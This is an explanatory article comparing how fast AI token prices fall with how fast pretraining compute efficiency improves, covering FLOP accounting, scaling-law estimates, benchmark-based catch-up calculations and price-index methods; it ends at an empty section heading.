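# Comparing falling AI inference prices with gains in pretraining compute efficiency

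## What the two figures measure and why they seem to disagree

Large language models use computing power when a developer trains them and again every time somebody runs them. For a given level of performance, both the compute needed for training and the price of running a model have fallen, and researchers have measured the two declines separately. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, a fall of about 3× per year. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a median of 50× per year.

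After one year at those rates, pretraining takes a third of the compute it took before, while the price falls to a fiftieth. After two years, the fractions are a ninth and 1/2,500. The difference is puzzling because many of the same advances, such as better training data and model designs, should reduce both pretraining compute and prices. The figures differ partly because they use different units. The pretraining figure counts arithmetic operations, which the developer performs once. The price figure is in dollars, which customers pay at every use and which cover hardware and profit as well as arithmetic.

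### The basic terms

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Companies sell access to their models by the token, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's output. The API price is a list price in dollars per million tokens, normally with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for those it reads.

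Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, typically billions of them. Pretraining sets their values by having the model predict each next token in a huge body of text and adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss measures the prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and lowering that probability to one quarter would raise the loss to 1.39.

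Customers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so price comparisons use benchmark scores. A benchmark is a standard test, such as MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), and the score is usually the percentage of right answers. Scores depend on post-training as well as pretraining. Post-training adjusts a pretrained model, for example by training it on instructions paired with good answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some goal. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

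### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Two approximations turn the size of a model into FLOP:

- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The factors of 2 and 6 both go back to Kaplan and colleagues, who derived them for models that use every parameter on every token. The 2 comes from matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

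A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so it may have many more parameters than are active for any one token. The active parameters largely determine its compute in both training and inference.

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, all active, on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2×10¹¹ = 1.2×10²² FLOP. Running it takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens uses 2×10¹³ FLOP, less than two billionths of the training compute. Once users have put 600 billion tokens through the model, three times the number it trained on, inference has used as much compute as training.

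The approximations leave out the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text, and this computation grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of the omitted part to the 2-per-parameter part equals the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). If the invented model has a width of 4,096, a context of 2,000 tokens adds about 4% to the computation per token, and a context of 49,000 tokens doubles it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also gives 2 FLOP per parameter as the limiting case for large models or short contexts. The rule is therefore more accurate for short questions than for tasks that involve long documents.

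### Factors per year and logarithms

Some researchers report a halving time and others a factor per year. A quantity that halves every *h* months halves 12/*h* times in a year, so the factor per year is 2 raised to the power 12/*h*. An 8-month halving time gives 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.8× per year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 8.4 months gives 2.7×. People commonly round both to 3×. The same conversion works for growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5× per year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year.

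A price fall measured over more or less than a year has to be converted to an annual rate. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% in February 2025 at $0.18. The price fell 208-fold in 1.9 years, which is about 17× per year (208 to the power 1/1.9). This calculation uses only the two endpoints, whereas Epoch AI fitted a line through all the cheapest models over the period.

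The table puts the published ranges for both figures on the same footing.

| Quantity | Halving time | Factor per year | Natural logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute, slow end of 95% interval | 14.3 months | 1.8× | 0.58 |
| Pretraining compute, central estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7× | 0.99 |
| Pretraining compute, fast end of 95% interval | 4.5 months | 6.3× | 1.85 |
| Token price, slowest trend | 3.8 months | 9× | 2.20 |
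| Token price, median trend | 2.1 months | 50× | 3.91 |
| Token price, fastest trend | 1.2 months | 900× | 6.80 |

The two ranges do not overlap, though the fastest plausible pretraining rate is fairly close to the slowest price trend. The pretraining range is an uncertainty interval for a single average rate, while the price range covers separate trends for different benchmarks and score levels.

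The last column uses logarithms because factors multiply. Suppose a 50× fall in price has two causes, one worth 10× and the other 5×. Their logarithms add up (2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91), so the 10× cause accounts for 59% of the fall and the 5× cause for 41%. Dividing each factor by 50 would instead give shares that total less than a third. On the logarithmic scale, a 3× rate (1.10) is 28% of a 50× rate (3.91), which leaves 2.81, or about 17× per year, unexplained. Hardware can account for some of that. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 1.49× per year since 2023, a logarithm of 0.40, which is about a tenth of the median price fall.

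### The price of a task as a product

What a customer pays to have a model finish a task is the product of four terms:

**task price = tokens per task × FLOP per token × dollars per usable FLOP × markup**

Tokens per task counts everything the model reads and writes, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. FLOP per token is roughly twice the number of active parameters. Dollars per usable FLOP is the provider's spending on computing divided by the number of operations used to serve customers. It depends on chip prices and on how busy the chips are, because a chip still costs money while it sits idle or waits for data. Markup is the price charged divided by the cost of serving.

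Suppose the invented model needs 5,000 tokens for some task. At 2×10¹⁰ FLOP per token, the task takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. Say the provider rents a chip for $1.80 an hour and gets 2×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second out of it. That is 7.2×10¹⁷ FLOP an hour at $2.5×10⁻¹⁸ each, so the task costs the provider $0.00025. With a markup of 2, the customer pays $0.0005, or $0.10 per million tokens.

Any of the four terms can change the price. If the provider halved its markup, the price would halve without any progress in AI. If a newer model cost half as much per token but wrote twice as many tokens, the task price would stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its token prices. It then divides the fall in the resulting price among competition, hardware and algorithms.

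Converting a token price to training compute takes four steps. Multiplying the token price by the number of tokens per task gives the price of the task. Dividing that by the markup gives the provider's cost of serving the task, and dividing the cost by dollars per usable FLOP gives the inference compute. Both figures are then in FLOP, but one measures inference compute and the other measures training compute, so the last step has to relate the two.

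That step matters because developers can trade training compute against inference compute. If the invented model had half the parameters and twice the training tokens, training it would still take 1.2×10²² FLOP, but producing each token would take half as much compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) names this trade, along with hardware and pricing, as one reason why raw prices fall so much faster than pretraining compute. Developers can use extra compute to train a small model for longer than usual, or to train it on a larger model's outputs, and make up for it by using less compute at inference.

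### Differences that remain in a common unit

The two figures measure different things, even when both are expressed in FLOP. Ho and colleagues held fixed the loss on two standard collections of text and excluded gains from post-training. Epoch AI held fixed a score on one of six benchmarks, which post-training can raise considerably. A better way to post-train small models may let a small model reach a score that once required a large one. That lowers the price of reaching the score without changing the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given loss.

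The rate at which prices fall also depends on the level of performance being compared. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving scores in the highest band fell by 31× per year, and in the lowest band by 1.7×. People who quote a single rate for "the same performance" may not realize that it depends on the level they chose.

The studies also cover different years. The models in the pretraining estimate date from 2012 to 2023, whereas Epoch AI's prices run from late 2021 to early 2025, so they overlap by only about two years. When Epoch AI dropped every model from before January 2024, its median rate of price decline rose from 50× to 200× per year. Gundlach and colleagues, whose prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, found a fall of only about 5× to 10× per year for the models offering the best performance for their price. They suggest that their figure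 is lower partly because it leaves out the unusually fast early period. That explanation fits poorly with Epoch AI's result, in which the fastest declines came after the start of 2024. Their other two reasons seem stronger: they counted the tokens each model used, and they included many more models.

The two figures also rest on different selections of models. Ho and colleagues had the necessary details for about 230 models, kept at most three from any one paper, and fitted a trend to those regardless of how well they performed. Epoch AI kept only models that were cheaper than every earlier one at the required score. Prices in a selection like Epoch AI's tend to fall faster than in the market as a whole. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 5.3× per year among the models with the best combinations of price and score, and 3.8× among all models. *Tiered Super-Moore's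 Law* (2026) divides the market into segments instead, and reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which is only 1.9× and 1.6× per year. These rates do not contradict the 50×, because they describe market segments rather than the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. But anyone who compared them with the pretraining figure would conclude that pretraining efficiency was improving faster than inference prices were falling.

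## Choosing a training-efficiency estimate

Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves range from about 1.6× to about 60× per year, and the rate of 3× per year is one of several. They disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers held different measures of performance fixed. Some measured the compute needed to reach a given loss on a collection of text, and others measured the compute needed to reach a given score on benchmarks. Anyone comparing training efficiency with a price trend has to choose an estimate that uses the same measure of performance as the trend.

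The estimates also mix two kinds of progress, catch-up and frontier. Catch-up progress is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. Suppose one developer is the first to reach some score, using 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another developer reaches it with 10²⁴. Catch-up progress at that score was 10× in the year. Frontier progress is how much more compute developers would have needed to build today's best model with last year's methods. Nobody trains that model with the older methods, so researchers have to infer frontier progress from how performance changes with compute.

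Catching up can be much faster, because developers can learn from a better model that already exists. One way is distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the evidence, gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the training compute, but it was not better than BERT.

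### Compute needed to reach a fixed loss

Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

- L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the dataset grows. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results of trained models.

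They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had trained on more data. For a model published in year Y, the effective parameters and effective data are:

- N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀))
- D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of progress. Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives the formula that the researchers fitted to their data:

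- L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months.

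The data were losses on WikiText, which is drawn from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version uses a single rate of progress for all the text collections. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result, but a wider 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to gains of 256× to 1.6× per year.

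The method cannot separate better algorithms from better data, since both lower the loss for a given N and D. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this is false and could bias the result. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the formula may attribute gains from one to the other. According to a review from Epoch AI, whose reviewer worked on the original estimate, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The review also uses updated data to widen the 95% interval to 1.5× to 64× per year, with the central estimate unchanged.

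The estimated rate implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues were wary of this number because they had not observed a gain that large in their data and thought some innovations might help only in large training runs. They also said their work was not compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. That matters for a comparison with prices, because small models that match older, larger ones are a major reason prices fall.

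### Gains that depend on the amount of compute

Using a single annual rate means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with old and new methods and looked for the innovations that could together account for a 22,000× efficiency gain.

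They started from the transformer, the design that most language models have used since its invention in 2017. They replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and most of these changes altered the compute requirement by less than 2×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier design that processes text one token at a time. At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9× more efficient. Multiplying the gains from the individual improvements would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding generous published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), they could account for a total gain of only about 76×.

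The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute to reach a fairly high loss but 29× as much to reach a lower one. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023, and got the following gains:

- 352× from the move from LSTMs to early transformers
- 3.7× from a better division of compute between parameters and data
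- 2.6× from everything else

The 3.7× gain comes from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

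Together, the three gains come to about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× per year. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the correction accounts for another 16%.

This makes an annual rate hard to interpret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay that draws on these experiments, describes a hypothetical case in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and after that only train larger models each year. By 2025, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown tenfold. A study using the LSTM as its baseline would report progress of about 39% per year, even though nobody had invented anything since 2018.

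Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found the same effect when they projected the efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. These models' efficiency grew by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stayed at 2× relative to ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero.

Replacing LSTMs with transformers reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance only once. Developers get further gains only by training bigger and more capable models, which a price trend at a fixed score leaves out. Part of the 3× rate may therefore not be reflected in the price of fixed performance. For training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues think the total gain over the period could be as little as 20×, or about 1.3× per year.

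The exact shares are less certain than the general point. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The two large innovations still made up most of the total when the researchers changed the difference between the curves' slopes by 25% in either direction, but the researchers acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. Ho and colleagues had used published results rather than experiments, and their formula gave the transformer almost the same value at different scales, only 6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. The experiments are better evidence on whether scale matters because they varied it directly.

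### Compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability

Price comparisons use benchmark scores, but a single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, C is 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

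They then related capability to training compute F:

- C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 per year.

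If two models have the same capability, then k × ln(F₁) + b₁ = k × ln(F₂) + b₂, so the ratio of their training compute is F₁/F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/k). For one year's rise in b, this ratio is exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or about 6×. This is a frontier estimate, because b comes from the most capable models of each period.

The result is very sensitive to k. With b rising by 0.297 per year, a k of 0.20 gives 4.4× and a k of 0.12 gives 12×. The three families have values across this range, and with the uncertainty in b the researchers put the rate anywhere from 1× to 50× per year. Other methods applied to the same collection of models also gave different answers:

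- Estimating k from all models with known compute gave 2.7× per year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so compute gets some of the credit for the methods.
- Looking at the models with the best methods for their compute, rather than the most capable ones, gave 9×.
- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×.
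- Following models of similar capability that used less and less compute gave a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

The formula also assumes that k is constant, meaning that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption, and the experiments with LSTMs suggest that it was false in the past.

The scores reflect post-training, but the compute estimates cover mostly pretraining. The 6× estimate therefore includes some of the gains from post-training but little of the compute used for it.

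### Catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025

The last method on that list measures catch-up progress directly. Epoch AI's review includes a larger calculation of this kind, from December 2025, with a median of 16× per year. The analyst combined estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the analyst selected the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

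The fitted rates ranged from 2× per year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at a score of 45. The higher rate is based on six models released within seven months. xAI's Grok 3 reached the score first with a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, although training methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The analyst also calculated a mean of 57× per year, giving more weight to the scores that seemed to have more reliable data.

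One critic objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute, which would make it easy for later models to look efficient. When the analyst repeated the calculation without these two models, the weighted mean fell by almost a quarter, to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection had been wrong, but the median is still the safer estimate because removing the two models didn't change it.

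Contamination is a more general worry, because later models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in their training data. Their developers may also have trained them with particular benchmarks in mind. Either would make catch-up look faster than it was. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for the second problem by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't publish. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones, less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. The check covered only benchmarks from 2024 or later, but it suggests that training for benchmarks explains little of the trend.

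Reasoning models pose a bigger problem for a comparison with prices. They write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which raises their scores without more pretraining compute but makes each answer cost more. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored higher than the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and probably cost more to run on the index. The catch-up calculation includes the saving in training compute but not the extra tokens.

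In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP of training. The analyst and the critic both forecast how little training compute a model would need to score 65 by 29 September 2026. The critic expected about 3×10²³ FLOP, a 12.7× reduction, with an 80% range of 6×10²² to 10²⁴. The analyst expected 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a 20× reduction. The date has passed, but checking the forecasts requires reliable compute estimates for the small models released since, and scores from the same version of the index. Without those, the forecasts show only that two people who disagreed about the method expected fairly similar results.

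### Training old and new methods side by side

Many developers do not disclose how much compute they used, which weakens all the estimates from released models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design and one public dataset. The designs ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of designs and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

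Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× per year. This is well below the 44× obtained by multiplying the two separate gains. The experiments with transformer components showed a similar shortfall.

Their rate is also well below 3×. Patel and Han name several possible reasons. Some innovations may help only in larger runs, their choice of designs and datasets may not include the best of each year, and scores on easy multiple-choice questions may depend on different data than scores on programming tasks. They also left out synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Some improvements in model design save compute or memory when the model is running but not in training, so they would lower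 prices without affecting this estimate. The experiment is most useful for showing that better data can matter more than better algorithms, though Patel and Han think careful filtering may help large models less.

A reproduction of GPT-2 points to a similar rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The dollar cost fell by roughly 600×, or 2.5× per year. The essay tentatively attributes 6× to cheaper hardware, 2.5× to using the hardware better, 5× to better learning algorithms and 8× to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so the gain in FLOP is 40×, or 1.7× per year.

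The same distinction applies to an often-quoted figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4× per year. He includes running models more efficiently on the hardware among these gains. Using his 4× as a rate in FLOP and then correcting for better use of hardware would therefore count that improvement twice.

After reviewing most of this evidence, Epoch AI's reviewer guessed that training efficiency, including post-training, improves by about 10× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The reviewer also gives a reason to doubt this guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× per year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. The review also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute and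 did much better on MMLU, and this implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× per year. Post-training is the hardest part to estimate because developers publish little about the compute it uses.

### Matching the estimate to the price trend

| Estimate | Held fixed | Period | Stages counted | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | About 3× |
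| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM, at each year's compute | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 2.1× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining compute; scores include post-training | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Catch-up calculation | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | 2023–2025 | Mostly pretraining compute; scores include post-training | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) |
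| Patel and Han | Average score on ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | Pretraining | 1.6× |

A price trend at a fixed benchmark score should be compared with a compute trend measured the same way. Comparing it with a compute trend at a fixed loss misattributes the effects of post-training to other causes, such as competition or cheaper hardware. The 3× rate is the right choice for questions about pretraining alone.

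The price trend and the efficiency estimate should also select models in the same way and cover the same years. The price trend for the cheapest model that reaches a given score tracks successive record-breaking models, as does the catch-up calculation. Both also cover recent models, whose developers rely heavily on post-training and distillation. Matching the two also makes some errors partly cancel. For example, if a model was trained on the benchmark questions, it will look both too cheap for its score and too efficient to train. Patel and Han also held benchmark scores fixed, but they left out post-training and distillation, so their 1.6× is a poor match for the prices of commercial models.

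Reasoning models need separate treatment because they generate extra tokens. Neither a token price nor the catch-up calculation includes those tokens, so the two can be compared. A task price does include them, so comparing it with the 16× efficiency gain, which doesn't, understates how fast inference is improving.

The closest available comparison uses the same index and method for prices and training compute. The analyst who did the catch-up calculation also tracked the lowest token price at each score, and found that it fell by a median of 37× per year and a weighted mean of 82×, compared with 16× and 57× for training compute. Prices fell faster than training compute by a factor of 2.3 per year on the medians and 1.4 on the means, far less than the 17× gap between Epoch AI's median price trend and the pretraining rate. The comparison is imperfect because the two trends are based on different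 models, as many commercial models have a published price but no reliable estimate of their training compute.

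## Choosing a token-price series

Estimates of how fast token prices fall range from 7% per year to 900× per year. Providers publish their prices, so researchers disagree less about the prices than about which models to compare and how to adjust for improvements in quality. Those choices determine which estimate of training efficiency a price series can be compared with.

### The cheapest model at a fixed score

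Epoch AI's 2025 analysis tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. It uses 36 price observations from November 2021 to February 2025 and six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of maths problems (MATH-500 and MATH level 5), the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers.

The analysts combined input and output prices, giving input three times the weight of output. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its blended price was 0.75 × $30 + 0.25 × $60 = $37.50 per million tokens. For models that the developer does not sell directly, such as Meta's Llama models, the analysts used the median price among the companies that host them. They left out reasoning models because those models generate extra tokens.

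The analysts then took three steps for each benchmark:

1. Whenever a model beat all earlier models, they made its score a threshold.
2. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it.
3. If this left at least four prices, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time.

The line has the form ln(price) = a − b × t, where t is time in years, so the price falls by a factor of exp(b) each year. A constant percentage fall fit the data much better than a constant fall in dollars.

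This produced 21 trends, with rates from 9× to 900× per year and a median of 50×. The slowest were for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, at about 9× or 10× per year on MMLU, HumanEval and Chatbot Arena. The fastest, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, consists of four prices within seven months. The median rose to 200× when the analysts used only data from January 2024 onwards, so they concluded that the decline had sped up. But they also thought that developers had become more likely since 2024 to train with particular benchmarks in mind, which would exaggerate the most recent declines.

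The 21 trends are also far from independent, because they reuse the same 36 prices. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12 per million tokens, is the last point in nine of the trends. If its scores overstate its ability, all nine are too steep.

### One trend in detail

The trend for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond contains six models.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line | Score |
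|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | $53.03 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | $4.68 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | $1.49 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | $1.38 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.70 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.08 | 53% |

The price fell about 312-fold in 1.75 years, from $37.50 at the first data point to $0.12 at the last, or about 27× per year (312^(1/1.75)). The fitted line falls about 660-fold over the same period, from $53.03 to $0.08, which gives the 40× per year that Epoch AI reports.

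The two rates differ because the line is fitted to all six prices, not just the endpoints. The price fell 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024 and hardly changed afterwards. The prices just before this drop are well above the line and those just after it are well below. This makes the line steeper, so it starts above GPT-4's price and ends below Phi 4's. A fitted line can also give the slower rate. For matching GPT-4 Turbo's 50%, the line gives about 47× per year and the endpoints about 80×.

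The scores also add some uncertainty. GPT-4's 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and Epoch AI assumed that score based on the result of a slightly later version of GPT-4. Scores on this benchmark have a standard error of about three percentage points, so Claude 3 Haiku, which also scored exactly 33%, could easily have missed the threshold. Phi 4 scored well above the threshold, so a model that only just matched GPT-4 might have been cheaper still, if a company had offered one.

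The rate of price decline also depends on how recently a model first reached the score. Between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% fell by only 8%. Over the same seven months, the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. A model that sets a record is often expensive, and at first it is the only one that qualifies. Once small models reach the same score, the price has much less room to fall.

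This helps to explain an older, often-quoted figure of a tenfold price fall per year. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave this early estimate. Appenzeller tracked the cheapest model with an MMLU score of at least 42. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens, and three years later it was a small Llama model at $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall. For a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 12× per year.

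Appenzeller weighted input and output prices equally, considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and acknowledged that developers could have trained on MMLU questions. Even so, Epoch AI's trend for matching GPT-3 on MMLU is similar, at about 12× per year. Appenzeller's tenfold figure is lower than Epoch AI's median mainly because it describes one benchmark, and the longer of the two series behind it follows a score that was already low by 2024.

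### Three ways to hold quality constant

Statisticians who compile price indices face a similar problem with computers and other products that improve quickly. They can follow the prices of the same products over time, estimate how much buyers pay for quality, or look for the cheapest product that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies all three methods to language models, using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Most of the prices were recovered from archived web pages, and the main results run from January 2025 to July 2026.

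A matched-model index compares each model's price with the same model's price a month earlier and averages the changes. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and its developer releases a much better one, also for $10. Neither price has changed, so the index stays flat, although customers now get more for their money. Zhu used this method and found that the logarithm of price fell by 0.07 per year, which is a price drop of about 7%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index.

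A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single measure of capability and fitted this equation, apart from an error term:

- ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ

Here α is a constant, β measures how much more providers charge for a more capable model, and δ has a separate value for each month. The change in δ is therefore the change in price at fixed capability. Zhu fitted the equation to overlapping 13-month periods, so that β could change over time, and joined the results into one series.

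The hedonic index fell by 0.51 per year in logarithms (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), so quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% per year (10% to 59%). Better models account for the whole decline. The average logarithm of list price rose by 0.07 per year, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by an amount worth 0.58 per year at the going price of capability, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

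Zhu also calculated the trend in the price of the cheapest model above a given capability. The logarithm of that price fell by 0.46 per year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 per year for those above the 75th percentile. The second figure is very uncertain. When Zhu varied the capability estimates within their margins of error, different models qualified, and the figure ranged from 0.22 to 1.45.

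| Series | Period | Annual fall in ln(price) | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest model, median trend | November 2021–February 2025 | 3.91 | 50× |
| Zhu, cheapest model, above 75th percentile | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.84 | 2.3× |
| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7× |
| Zhu, cheapest model, above median | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.46 | 1.6× |
| Zhu, matched-model index | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07× |

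Zhu's cheapest-model trends are also slow, so the choice of method does not explain most of the gap between 50× and the other rates. The thresholds probably matter more. Epoch AI started each trend when a single model had just set a record. In January 2025, by contrast, about 14 models already exceeded Zhu's lower threshold and about seven exceeded the higher one, so buyers may have had cheap options by then. Zhu's main results also leave out the steep price falls of 2024.

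### A decline that came in steps

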